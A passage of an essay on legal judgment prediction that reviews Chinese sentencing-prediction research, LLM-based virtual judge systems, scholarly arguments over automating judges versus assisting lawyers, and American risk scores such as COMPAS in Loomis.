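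That use fits the input, since a draft decision already names the charges. But the checker would give only its own number, without reasons, which is the kind of check that Medvedeva and McBride oppose. If it flagged every sentence for which its total was more than 20% above or below the judge's, it would have flagged about 60% of the sentences in the test data. Judges would soon learn to ignore it or, if they trusted it, would change sentences without knowing why.

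### Should the conference have published it?

The paper appeared at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, and caused an argument among researchers. Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) used it as a test case in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, asking whether the conference should have accepted it, who should make such decisions, and on what basis.

The critics first examined the data, using questions from existing proposals for documenting datasets. The paper doesn't mention whether anyone told the defendants or whether an ethics board reviewed the project. The dataset omits first names but keeps surnames and places, which may be enough to identify defendants in a small community or an ethnic minority. It treats the judges' sentences as the correct answers, but the paper doesn't mention who the judges were or whether they treated some groups more harshly.

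Leins and colleagues also objected that the dataset would still record a person as guilty after a court overturned the conviction. This objection is stronger than they realised, because ordinary criminal courts decided most of these cases and higher courts can reverse such decisions. Leins and colleagues describe the cases as rulings of the Supreme People's Court, which nobody can appeal, but that court only publishes them.

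Much of the debate concerned "dual use", the use of a system for something other than its intended purpose. Leins and colleagues were more worried about the intended purpose. They asked how much weight a judge should give to the predicted term and what biases the model had picked up. They cited Helen Nissenbaum's warning from the 1990s that software blurs responsibility, because many people build it, its developers avoid liability and everyone else blames the computer. A prisoner with an excessive sentence might be unable to tell whether the fault lay with the judge, the company or the old judgments in the training data.

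They suggest that algorithms perhaps should not be used at all in decisions about freedom or life. They give little support for this, and they do not distinguish between setting a sentence and prompting a judge to reconsider one. A checker that only prompted judges to reconsider unusually long sentences might protect defendants, if it were accurate.

Leins and colleagues looked to biology for an example of who decides whether research can be published. When the virologist Ron Fouchier made a bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets, the Dutch government required him to obtain an export licence before publishing. EMNLP had no comparable procedure in 2019, and its call for papers gave reviewers no ethical standard to apply. In its 2020 call, the conference adopted a code of ethics and reserved the right to reject papers that violated it. Leins and colleagues never said outright that the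 conference should have rejected the paper, and they doubted that the association behind the conference could or should act as a gatekeeper. Their firmest proposal was that anyone who publishes a new dataset should describe its origins and risks in a data statement.

### The defence of academic freedom

Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, thought publication was justified. They had a stake in the question because they had co-authored the first Strasbourg study, which also relied on public judgments.

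Tsarapatsanis and Aletras base their main argument on academic freedom, which they value both for its results and as part of researchers' dignity. They therefore argue that an ethical assessment should presume that the research may go ahead. Critics need evidence that harm is probable to overturn this presumption, because almost any research could conceivably lead to harm. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras saw no sign that the Chinese authorities intended to let an algorithm decide cases. They said this would be a radical reform of the courts, but noted that they were not experts on China.

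They did not consider some relevant evidence. The overview of the 2018 competition says that its task is to "train a machine judge" and lists judges among the people a good system could help. One of its co-authors worked at the Supreme People's Court. A team from the Anhui High Court entered the competition and scored 72.24 on prison terms. This evidence plainly shows official interest in a system that informs judges, which is what Leins and colleagues had asked about, though it does not point to a plan to replace judges. Chinese courts have deployed alerts about unusual sentences.

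Even so, a court that wants such a system can build one without the paper by Chen and colleagues. Publishing one more method may do little harm, even if using it would do a lot. The presumption of freedom is a good defence of publishing the paper, but not of using the checker it recommends.

Tsarapatsanis and Aletras insist that researchers must not bear the burden of proof, and nobody can prove that a method will never do harm. However, researchers know their data and their clients, while outsiders may be unable to find out what a court is planning. If critics must supply all the evidence, research is easier to publish when its details are secret. A data statement would ease this problem by requiring researchers to disclose what they know, though critics would still have to make the case against them.

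The second argument concerns privacy. The European Union and Australia protect personal data strictly, but many countries do not, and Tsarapatsanis and Aletras ask why a Chinese team should have to follow European norms. They point to an older tradition in which open trials protect people from abuse by the state. They also say the dataset did little to intrude further on privacy, because the judgments were already public.

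The tradition of open justice exists to keep judges in check, so it best supports research that scrutinises courts, such as a study of whether judges punish migrants more severely. It gives less support to a tool that suggests the next defendant's sentence. Copies of a dataset may also survive after a court corrects or withdraws a judgment. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras considered harm from reopened cases practically impossible, partly because supreme courts issue final judgments, but they had repeated the mistake about where the cases came from.

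Finally, they warn against "moralism", or overdoing morality. They argue that a research community may require its members to obey the law and respect minimal norms, such as not harming others, but should not make them serve a particular idea of the social good. This argument is a sound objection to banning a whole topic because some researchers find it repugnant. It does not settle the dispute over prison terms, because an unjustly long sentence is a harm by any standard, and the two sides still disagree about how likely that harm is. Valvoda and colleagues later raised a different objection, which concerns the judge's role and would apply even to an accurate system.

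### Virtual judges that explain themselves

Research on the dataset continued. Newer systems use language models to write reasons before making a prediction, which seems to answer the complaint that a number alone doesn't explain the result.

*VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a panel of court staff, with a language model in each role. A clerk extracts the key facts and an assistant finds relevant laws. A case-handling judge drafts an opinion, which a supervisor compares with the law, similar cases and short rules that the system has drawn from earlier cases. If the supervisor rejects the draft, the judge revises it, up to three times. A presiding judge then gives the verdict.

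In one example, a man at a barbecue stall hits a stranger with a beer bottle because the stranger looked at him. The charge in the first draft is intentional injury. The supervisor objects that the attack was an unprovoked outburst in a public place, and the system changes the charge to picking quarrels and provoking trouble, which is what the court had decided.

The researchers also used the known verdicts in training. If a model's answer matched the court's result, they kept it as an example. If it didn't, they had another model suggest what had gone wrong, and used the corrected answer to teach the drafting judge which of two arguments to prefer. The system adds a case and its reasoning to its store of precedents only if its final verdict was right.

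On the 2018 data, VERDICT predicted the right charge in 82.40% of cases and the right range for the prison term in 39.76%. Liao and colleagues also tested it on 8,199 judgments from 2025 or later, which could not have been in the underlying models' training data, and the figures rose to 85.84% and 45.68%. This is good evidence against memorisation, though the facts still came from finished judgments. They removed personal details from the new cases, a precaution Leins and colleagues would have welcomed.

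*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how a model looks up the law. Suppose a man borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. Whether this is fraud or theft depends on whether the owner meant to give the phone up, so a search for "elements of the crime of fraud" misses the relevant distinction. LegalEvolver learns to search for that distinction in four collections: laws, similar cases, official interpretations and sentencing guidelines.

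Its training begins with many attempts at each case. The researchers kept the attempts in which the article, charge and prison term all matched the judgment, and trained the model to imitate them. They then had another language model compare better and worse attempts at the same case and turn the differences into criteria for a good search. In the next stage, the model earned a reward

R = λ₁ × outcome + λ₂ × format + λ₃ × search quality

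where the λs set the weight of each part. After each round, the researchers updated the criteria using the improved model's attempts. The result was 79.4% accuracy on charges and 22.1% on prison terms. The terms figure is not comparable with VERDICT's, because LegalEvolver's test gave rare charges as much space as common ones. Training with the same method but without the search criteria gave 78.2% and 21.2%, so better searching added about one percentage point.

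*GLARE* (Yang, Deng and Dou, 2025) describes an earlier system from the same university that relies even more explicitly on the known verdict. The researchers gave a language model the facts of an old case and the correct charge, and asked it to explain why that charge applied and similar ones did not. The system then uses these explanations as examples for new cases.

### Stated purpose and measured task

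According to their ethics statements, VERDICT is an assistant that offers suggestions, with human judges as the final safeguard, and LegalEvolver is for research only and must not replace legal professionals or judges. The tests do not measure how well the systems perform in these limited roles.

| System | Stated purpose | What the researchers scored | Who assessed the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
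| Chen and colleagues | Anonymous checker when judges review a sentence | Closeness to the court's prison term | It gives none |
| *GLARE* | Recommendations to judges | Match with the court's article and charge | Its developers, in a worked example |
| *VERDICT* | Assistant to judges | Match with the court's article, charge and range of prison term | Its developers, in a worked example |
| *LegalEvolver* | Research only | Match with the court's article, charge and prison term; quality of searches | Nobody; language models graded the searches |

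Testing whether VERDICT assists judges would require giving it to some judges and not others and comparing their decisions, which its developers did not do. They gave the system the job of a judge, despite what the ethics statement says. Their instructions describe the "presiding judge" as the final decision-making agent, and the answer form has fields for months in prison, life imprisonment and the death penalty.

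LegalEvolver's disclaimer fits its tests better. Matching old verdicts is a reasonable way to compare search methods, and the disclaimer states that any practical use would need further validation and checks for bias. But it does not bind anyone who downloads the system. A research-only disclaimer also need not stop researchers from examining a system's explanations. *NyayaRAG* (2025), which presents an Indian prediction system, has a similar disclaimer, but its developers still asked legal professionals to assess the explanations.

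### Reasons that lead to a known verdict

An explanation that ends in the court's verdict is some evidence of sound reasoning, but the evidence is weaker if unsound reasoning often reaches the same verdict. Suppose half of a model's explanations are sound, and that sound ones reach the court's charge 90% of the time and unsound ones 60% of the time. Out of 100 explanations, a filter that checks only the charge would keep 45 sound ones and 30 unsound ones, so 40% of the training examples would be unsound. If unsound explanations reached the court's charge only 5% of the time, about 95% of the examples would be sound.

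The Chinese data are probably closer to the first case, because a few charges dominate and facts sections written after conviction tend to fit the charge. LegalEvolver's filter is stricter because the prison term must match too, but predicting the exact number of months involves a good deal of luck. Such a filter also discards good reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) argues that sound reasoning should count for more than a correct prediction, since a model's prediction may differ from the court's decision because the case is ambiguous.

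One defence of these methods is that human judges also sometimes reach a conclusion first and work out the reasons later. Nobody rejects a judgment on that ground alone, but lawyers do check whether the evidence and the law support the reasons, and these methods lack that check.

Where researchers have taken that step, models have often given good answers without good reasons. In the Polish exam described in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4% accuracy when it could look up legal sources, but its written judgment earned 37 points out of 100. That model dates from early 2025, so the result is better evidence of how the two kinds of test differ than of what current models can do.

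Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested how well a model identified innocent defendants. Other researchers had trained it partly on invented cases of innocence, based on the Chinese data. It did well on similar invented cases, but it predicted a guilty verdict in 82.93% of real cases in which South Korean courts had acquitted the defendant. Jeong and Lee think it had learned to spot artificial signs of innocence. The change of country may also have contributed.

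Jeong and Lee's remedy is to have the language model also play a defence lawyer, who attacks each step of the judge's reasoning. This cut the rate of false guilty verdicts on the Korean cases to 16.69%. On the Chinese data it cut the rate from 53.21% to 10.71%, but the share of guilty defendants acquitted rose from 3.93% to 33.93%. They accept that the lawyer acts as a counterweight and does not improve the reasoning itself.

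Two papers check the reasons more directly. *LegalReasoner* (2025) presents a system that checks each step of an argument for types of error defined by legal experts, such as a mismatch between the facts and the reasoning. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments to build lists of the issues that each court had decided. An answer gets up to five points for the right result, two for covering the issues and three for resolving them as the court did. Two groups of lawyers who applied these lists agreed closely, but the language models in the study tended to mark too generously.

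Lee and colleagues left out decisions that depend on a judge's discretion, such as prison terms. If the law allows anything from six months to two years, a judge could have good reasons for either eight months or fourteen. GLARE also omits prison terms, calling them subjective. VERDICT and LegalEvolver, however, count only the court's choice as correct.

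## The argument that imitating judges is riskier than supporting legal professionals

A system that earns marks only for matching the court's choice is learning to act like a judge. Valvoda and colleagues think that much research on language technology for law has taken this direction without anyone deciding that it should. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many legal datasets consist of text that judges wrote.
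2. A model trained on this text imitates a judge.
3. Judging requires moral decisions on the public's behalf and reasons that the public can accept, and current models can supply neither.
4. Even a model that could supply both would concentrate power, make the legal system more fragile and leave nobody clearly responsible.
5. Lawyers' work is less exposed to these problems, so it is a better place for automation.

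The argument mainly concerns common-law countries, where rulings bind later courts. Valvoda and colleagues do not want research on judges to stop, and they suggest that refusing to use language technology in law could be a moral failure, like withholding a new medical treatment.

### Whose words the models learn from

Judges choose which facts go into a judgment and which earlier cases to cite. In the COLIEE competition, a model is given a judgment with its citations blanked out and has to identify the cases the judge cited. Judges mostly cite cases that support their decision, so the precedents that the losing side relied on tend to be missing from the answer key. The test also doesn't account for whether a case helps or hurts a client, which is the first thing a lawyer wants to know.

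Question-answering tests have a similar slant. In one dataset, 16,604 of the 26,365 questions (63%) require analyzing a case. Answering a typical question means deciding a case with simplified facts, for example by determining what crime two people committed when they brought more than 1.5 million yuan of counterfeit money into China.

The results also leave out lawyers' choices about which violations to allege. The European Court of Human Rights rules only on the violations that an applicant alleges. A typical dataset marks an article of the Convention as 1 if the Court found a violation and 0 if it did not, so a 0 can mean that the Court rejected the complaint or that nobody made it. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, separated the two. Their standard models reached an F1-score of about 75 out of 100 on violations, but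 the best of them scored only 10.09 on rejected complaints, slightly below the 11.12 for random guessing.

They then built a model that estimates whether a lawyer would invoke an article and, separately, whether the Court would agree:

P(rejected) = P(claimed) × (1 − P(violation, if claimed))

If there is an 80% chance that a lawyer invokes Article 8 and a 25% chance that the Court would then find a violation, the chance that the lawyer invokes it and the Court rejects the complaint is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. This model scored 24.01 on rejected complaints, which is still poor. A shortage of examples does not explain the difficulty. For Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, the training data contained more rejected complaints than successful ones, yet the standard models did not identify any of the rejections correctly. The researchers suspect that judges usually reject a complaint by explaining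 how it differs from an earlier successful one, and that these differences follow no typical pattern.

These results suggest that the second premise overstates how well the models of 2022 imitated judges, because a system that can hardly recognise a rejected complaint imitates a judge poorly. Today's large language models raise a different doubt, because they also learn from lawyers' writing, textbooks and other sources. But researchers still commonly score them against court decisions, which favours models that behave like a court, whatever they learned from.

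### Why a ruling differs from a tumour

In their 2022 paper, Valvoda and colleagues call it naive to compare predicting court decisions with diagnosing disease, because judges can change what counts as a violation of the law, while a tumour is either there or not. People who favour prediction in court sometimes make this comparison, arguing that if hospitals should use software that recognises skin cancer better than doctors do, courts should use software that recognises violations.

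Bex and Prakken (2020), in *The legal prediction industry*, find another flaw in the comparison. A laboratory can examine the cells under a microscope and show whether the doctor or the software was right. A legal predictor has no such check, because its developers compare its answers with the judge's. The medical equivalent would be software that predicts the doctor's diagnosis and is marked correct even when that diagnosis is wrong. This test could never show that the software was better than the doctor, because a perfect score would mean only that the two always agreed.

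Both kinds of question arise in Anna Reid's case. The date the company decided to dismiss her is a fact, even if nobody can now prove it. Whether a text message counts as a report of a safety hazard has no settled answer until an appeal court gives one. The 2022 paper's claim that the validity of a decision depends solely on the judge's best intentions is too strong, because a well-meaning judge can still misread a statute. Bex and Prakken avoid this problem by accepting that a ruling can be legally wrong. Their objection is that a dataset of rulings does not show which ones are.

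### Why the judge's role carries more risk

The third premise depends on how people measure success. A lawyer's argument succeeds if it persuades a judge, which researchers can check. According to Valvoda and colleagues, a judge's ruling has to persuade the litigants, politicians, scholars and the general public, who disagree about what is just. Its effect on the law may take years to appear. Their example is *Roe v. Wade*, in which the US Supreme Court had to consider the morality of abortion, the powers of the states and how to read an old constitution in a changed society. The Court overturned that ruling in 2022. Past decisions may help someone predict such a reversal, but not decide whether the Court should make it.

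They see less difference between the two roles in dealing with evidence, because text alone is a poor basis for either job. A judge has to decide whether a witness is honest, and a lawyer has to question the witness and notice how a jury reacts.

The fourth premise would apply even to a system that did all this well. Judges work for the state and are supposed to decide similar cases alike, so a government has good reason to buy one system for all its courts. England had 3,174 judicial posts in 2020, and judges who work separately can notice and correct each other's mistakes. A single system would remove much of that protection and expose every court to the same power cut or cyberattack. A fast court system could also apply a bad precedent to thousands of cases before anyone had time to challenge it.

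Responsibility would also become unclear. Valvoda and colleagues compare courts with self-driving cars. Manufacturers usually deny responsibility for a crash if the software was only assisting the driver, and accept it if the car was driving itself. It is uncertain who is liable in between, when the driver is supposed to take over if something goes wrong. A court would be in this position if software did part of the legal reasoning and a judge watched for failures. Unlike software, judges also have to live under the law they make.

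Some scholars have proposed a compromise in which software decides cases in the lowest courts and human judges hear the appeals, so that experienced people continue to develop the law. The savings depend on a judgment being cheaper to review than to write. If human review came only on appeal, losing parties who could not afford to appeal would never have a human judge. Valvoda and colleagues consider a mix of people and software the most sensible approach, but they warn that people may overestimate the software and defer to it.

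### What they want for lawyers

Lawyers are less exposed to these risks because they compete. Law firms choose their own tools, so a faulty product harms the clients of the firms that use it rather than everyone who goes to court. Clients can move to another firm or sue for malpractice. Valvoda and colleagues concede that one or two suppliers might dominate the market. Competition could also be weaker than it looks if rival products run on the same language model and miss the same arguments.

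The lawyer's simpler measure of success also has a drawback, because a tool designed only to persuade may produce a misleading argument that wins. That shifts some of the risk from the lawyer's office to the court. The comparison also covers only damage to the legal system, and a client can lose a home because of bad advice even if the mistake sets no precedent.

Valvoda and colleagues ask researchers to make more use of what lawyers write. Data on legal claims would let a model distinguish a rejected complaint from one that nobody made. Collections of briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to a court, would let a lawyer estimate the chances of a particular argument and find precedents that judges left out. In *Does Lawyering Matter?*, Tippett, Alexander and colleagues already predict judicial decisions from briefs. Valvoda and colleagues also want explanations that the public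 can scrutinise, a variety of human or machine decision-makers, and a clear rule about who is responsible for a system's actions.

However, better data would not prevent courts from using prediction. A model that predicts the result from both sides' briefs uses much of the same information as a judge and produces the same kind of output. It would be more useful to Reid's lawyer than a model that needs the finished judgment, but it would also be more useful to a government that wanted fewer judges.

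### Which professionals, and what help?

Mahari and colleagues make a more practical argument against outcome prediction, which is that it has little in common with what lawyers do. For example, most disputes never reach the US Supreme Court, and its reasoning is probably not typical of lower courts, so a model that sorts the Court's opinions by result helps few people. In a survey of more than 50 senior lawyers from 17 countries on a Harvard Law School course, document review, drafting and legal research stood out as useful applications. Mahari and colleagues therefore recommend tools that check whether a precedent is still valid, find the exact passage to cite or search a firm's own files.

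Lawyers do forecast outcomes, though. Reid's lawyer cannot advise her on a settlement without estimating her chances. The objection is strong against studies that predict a result from the judge's own account of the facts, but weaker against forecasts from claim forms and briefs. The survey also left out people who cannot afford a lawyer, and Mahari and colleagues acknowledge that its respondents do not represent the whole profession.

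They would still allow prediction to be used for deciding small disputes, exposing bias, and simulating the habits of a particular judge or court to help people plan their cases. The last use can involve the kind of profiling that France restricts. Letting software decide small disputes is in tension with their warning about automated judgments. It would replace the judge in cases where people are least likely to have a lawyer who could spot a mistake. These cases may also matter a lot to the people involved, such as a worker owed £500 in wages.

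The phrase "legal professionals" also covers both lawyers and judges, and the risks of helping them differ. Valvoda and colleagues mainly defend help for lawyers. Mahari and colleagues focus mostly on lawyers and the public, but they also suggest that summaries could help judges understand lawyers' filings. If the company's lawyer relies on a bad summary of Reid's evidence, Reid's lawyer can correct it at the hearing, but if the judge relies on it in private, the two sides may never find out.

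Some evidence suggests that software can help officials make better decisions. In *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, Prakken (2024) describes Tessec, a Dutch system from the 1980s that supported administrative decisions. Reviewers found errors in 34 of 50 cases decided before its introduction and in 18 of 50 decided afterwards. The samples were small, and other changes might explain part of the improvement. But the study measured the quality of decisions people made with the system's help, which a prediction score does not measure.

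### How forecasts change the cases that courts hear

Even a forecast that only lawyers and their clients use can affect the law. Suppose 500 workers a year have a certain type of claim, and 30% of such claims succeed. Without forecasts, the tribunal hears all 500 and upholds 150. Now suppose each worker learns from a popular forecasting service that the chance of success is 30%, and 400 of them give up. If those 400 are a random selection, the tribunal hears 100 claims and upholds 30.

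| | Without forecasts | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims heard | 500 | 100 |
| Wins | 150 | 30 |
| Losses | 350 | 70 |
| Success rate | 30% | 30% |

The next dataset will contain 30 wins instead of 150, but the success rate will be the same. Anyone who checks the forecast against new judgments will conclude that it is as accurate as before, even though 120 people, who do not appear in the data, gave up claims they would have won.

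The tribunal and the courts above it also get fewer chances to change the rule. If each claim has a 1 in 200 chance of leading to an appeal that changes the rule, the chance of at least one such appeal is about 92% with 500 claims (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰) and about 39% with 100.

A better forecaster would mostly discourage people with weak claims, which would save them money and spare the tribunal some work. But a claim that could change the law may look weak because earlier courts rejected claims like it. If tribunals have always held that a text message is too informal to count as a report, an accurate forecaster will rate Reid's chances as low. If everyone in her position gives up because of such predictions, no appeal court will ever reconsider the rule.

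Forecasts can also encourage people to sue. A worker who wrongly believes that nobody wins might file a claim after learning that 30% do. Whether forecasts lead to more or fewer claims therefore depends on what people believed before, and the effect could differ between types of dispute. Courts can only make law from the cases that people bring, so this possible effect on claims weakens the argument that helping lawyers is safe because lawyers do not make law.

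### The case for prediction

One defence of forecasting comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. In his 1897 lecture "The Path of the Law", he asked his audience to look at the law as a bad man would, someone who does not care about moral duties but wants to know what the courts will do to him if he breaks a contract. Holmes defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, lawyers sell predictions, and software that makes better predictions does the central job of the profession.

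Holmes's theory suits a client better than a judge. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a judge who asks what the law requires needs a reason to decide one way or the other, not a prediction of his or her own behaviour. So the theory gives good grounds for letting Reid's lawyer use a forecast, but it gives none for letting the tribunal follow it.

The practical case for forecasting is strongest where people have no lawyer. Mahari and colleagues cite a finding that low-income Americans receive no help or inadequate help with about 92% of their civil legal problems. Even if a rough forecast is worse than a good lawyer's advice, it may be much better than nothing. However, Engstrom (2023) doubts that legal technology will soon make litigation fairer, because large companies, law firms and technology companies have better access to data and expertise. Bex and Prakken give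 another reason to expect this imbalance. A company that is often in court gains from a forecaster that is only slightly better than its own staff, because the gains add up over many cases. Reid has only one case, and she could lose it entirely by relying on a wrong forecast.

Prediction can also expose unfair judging. Bex and Prakken mention courts that treat similar cases more strictly than other courts do, and the influence of judges' political preferences. For this purpose, it helps if a model imitates judges faithfully, including their faults. Any patterns found this way still need careful study. For example, a well-known paper suggested that judges become stricter just before lunch, but other researchers dispute that result.

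### Volokh's AI judge

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) rejects the distinction between lawyers and judges. He imagines a program that regularly beats human lawyers in brief-writing competitions. It could write the best argument for each possible result in a case and then choose the most persuasive one. He thinks turning this program into a judge would be little harder than building it.

Volokh would test the program against average human judges. Ten judges and the program might each write opinions in ten cases, and a panel of experts would compare the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge, however it reached its answers. It would start by drafting opinions for judges and, if they regularly adopted its drafts, would move on to deciding cases itself. Volokh wrote this as a thought experiment and accepted that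 adopting it would probably require changes to the US Constitution. He saw hacking and people exploiting glitches as the main practical dangers.

His comparison with human judges is fairer than one with a perfect judge. Human judges make mistakes, and there are too few of them, which hurts people who wait years for a hearing. The test is also stricter than checking whether a system agrees with old verdicts, because experts have to read its reasons and find them convincing. The program could in principle write a better opinion than the real court.

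Valvoda and colleagues also describe a successful ruling as a persuasive one, so their disagreement with Volokh is partly about who needs persuading. He would trust a panel of experts, while they think a ruling must persuade the public and the politicians who answer to it. A panel can also find an opinion convincing because its members don't know what the opinion left out.

Comparing average error rates can miss the brittleness that worries Valvoda and colleagues. Suppose 100 judges decide 100 claims each, and each judge gets ten wrong, for various reasons. A program decides the same 10,000 claims and gets 800 wrong, compared with the judges' 1,000. But if all 800 mistakes concern workers who reported a hazard by text message, everyone in Reid's position loses, and an appeal court sees no conflicting rulings that might alert it to the problem. A test of ten randomly chosen claims would have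 a 43% chance of including none of that type.

One advantage of a shared mistake is that, once somebody discovers it, a single correction can fix every later case. People can reduce the danger by testing the program on far more cases and publishing its rulings. They could also keep several independent systems, which is close to what Valvoda and colleagues recommend. Researchers have since tried language models on appeals, but the experiments mostly measure the quality of rulings, not the effects of giving every court the same judge.

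### What a forecast tells a judge

Bex and Prakken defend prediction for researchers and litigants but think it offers judges almost nothing. Their 2021 paper, *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, begins with the opposing argument that if a predictor is usually right, its answer must be the normal decision, and a judge who disagrees should explain why. Prakken quotes a Dutch judge who expected in 2018 that courts would soon work this way.

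They reply that a success rate for a group of cases does not apply to a single case that the judge knows more about. Suppose a system predicts that the claimant will lose in each of 100 cases and is right in 80. Sixty of the cases are clear, and it gets 58 of them right. It gets only 22 of the 40 hard cases right, or 55%. A judge who has read Reid's file knows that her case is hard, so the 80% figure does not apply to it. But the judge had to study the case to learn this, and the forecast was supposed to inform that study.

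This is less of a problem if the system can identify which cases are clear, as the American model built by Lera and colleagues sometimes could. But even a reliable probability is not a legal reason. In an example from the 2020 paper, a judge thinks it relevant that a defendant would lose a job by going to prison. Employment is related to where people live, so a statistical model may learn to use the defendant's address, but a judge could not justify a prison sentence by saying that the defendant lived in the Bronx.

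Bex and Prakken therefore conclude that judges should not use predictors that cannot justify their answers in legal terms. If a predictor can give such a justification, the judge should consider its reasons and ignore its success rate. They have no objection in principle to software that estimates facts outside a judge's expertise, such as the nitrogen emissions from a project that needs a permit. Technical experts can establish whether such software is reliable.

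In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken concede that if research showed judges would make fewer mistakes by always following a predictor, a legal system whose main aim was to minimise mistakes would have no reason in principle to refuse. Banks take this approach to loans, accepting some unfair refusals in return for smaller losses overall. But Bex and Prakken think that most legal procedures aim instead at justice in the individual case.

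Such research would need a way to identify mistakes that does not depend on whether judges agree with the predictor. If every judge followed the predictor, its accuracy would rise to 100% and its mistakes would look like the law. This feedback would be more direct than the loss of claims, because judges' own decisions would add the forecasts to the next dataset.

The sources defend different kinds of help:

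| Source | For lawyers and litigants | For judges |
|---|---|---|
| Valvoda and colleagues | The more promising place for automation | Limited help, with people assessing witnesses and making moral decisions |
| Mahari and colleagues | Research, drafting, plainer legal language, forecasts of a court's habits | Summaries of filings |
| Volokh | Programs that write briefs | Programs that draft opinions and later decide cases |
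| Bex and Prakken | Estimates of the chance of success | Estimates of technical facts, and predictions only for their legal reasons |

Prakken later took a stricter position on litigants' use of forecasters. In 2024 he thought a forecaster might be useful to them if the relevant legal factors were stable, there were enough data, and the system could discuss the case with its user. He also thought it would need an explicit model of legal knowledge.

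### What more capable models would change

Valvoda and colleagues wrote that legal models could not give reasons for their decisions. Language models now write reasons fluently, but it remains an open question whether those reasons are sound and whether they explain how the model reached its result. Models can also process images and sound, which gives them access to a witness's voice and face, though not a reliable way to detect lies. A system that looks up new rulings can be more up to date than its training data. The technical objections are therefore weaker than they were in 2023, as Valvoda and colleagues expected.

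A narrower version of the moral premise still holds. A capable model might write a more thoughtful opinion on abortion than many judges could, but that ability would not give it the authority to settle the question for everyone else. A legislature could grant that authority by law, as Volokh's proposal would require, but voters would have to decide whether they wanted a court that they could not hold to account in the usual ways.

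Better models could make the concentration of power worse, because courts have more reason to adopt a system that works well and less reason to keep people who can work without it. Such models would make fewer mistakes, but one system's mistakes would still affect every court that used it. Accountability depends mainly on rules and institutions. A law can name the judge as responsible, but this achieves little if the judge signs hundreds of machine-written rulings a week without time to read them. Forecasts may also affect claims more as they become more accurate, since people are more likely to follow a forecast they trust.

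The argument about making law is strongest for appeal courts in common-law countries. It is weaker for a Chinese criminal court that sets a prison term, because the ruling has less effect on later cases. But the need for someone to answer for the decision is just as great there, because the defendant loses the same years of freedom.

The remaining argument is mainly against letting a single system decide court cases, either openly or through judges who have stopped checking it. It gives little reason to object to a researcher who predicts old verdicts to find bias.

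## Forecasts shown to judges: American risk scores and Chinese sentencing alerts

Some courts already show judges a forecast while a case is open. These systems both predict and assist, because they give the judge a prediction to consider but leave the decision to the judge.

An American risk score estimates what a defendant will do, such as miss a court date or commit another crime, while a Chinese sentencing alert compares a judge's draft with what courts usually decide in similar cases. Chinese courts do not score defendants' risk of reoffending, according to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), though some estimate the "social harm" of a case from past cases against other people.

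Only the Chinese alert predicts the court's decision, and its mistakes are harder to detect. A risk score can be checked later, at least for defendants who are released, against whether they return to court. When the alert flags a sentence as different from the usual one, the sentence may be a mistake, or it may be right for an unusual case.

### What Wisconsin allowed in *Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate risk from one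 to ten. Loomis scored high on all three scales, which predict misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

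Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the developer kept the calculation secret. He also objected that the scores described a group rather than him and were based partly on his sex. The court rejected all three arguments. It said he could check the answers about his criminal record and dispute the result with other evidence. It also said that leaving sex out would make the scores inaccurate for both men and women. The court accepted that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. For example, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision will get a medium or high score for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The court still thought such a score useful alongside other information.

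The court therefore allowed judges to consider a score when deciding whether a low-risk offender can avoid prison, whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and on what conditions. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score may not be the deciding factor on supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the calculation is secret, that the score relies on group data, that the tool may be racially biased, that no study has validated it in Wisconsin, and that it was not developed for sentencing.

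These limits are hard to apply. If the only alternative to prison is supervision, a judge who decides that supervision is unsafe has decided on prison. Judges must also give reasons independent of the score, but they can nearly always cite the crime and the defendant's record, so those reasons don't show whether the score made a difference. The trial judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score. Nobody can check that in a single case, but researchers can compare many decisions made with and without a score.

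### Kentucky's short-lived change

Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the effects, said judges were "going back to their prior ways".

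A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the scores from other changes at the time. But the decline is the opposite of what one would expect if judges had gradually come to depend on the scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores, describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac that found a similar decline in Virginia, where a tool introduced in 2003 recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Judges did not always make better decisions when they departed from the tool's advice. Race predicted these departures, and Black defendants tended to get longer sentences.

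### A randomised trial in Dane County

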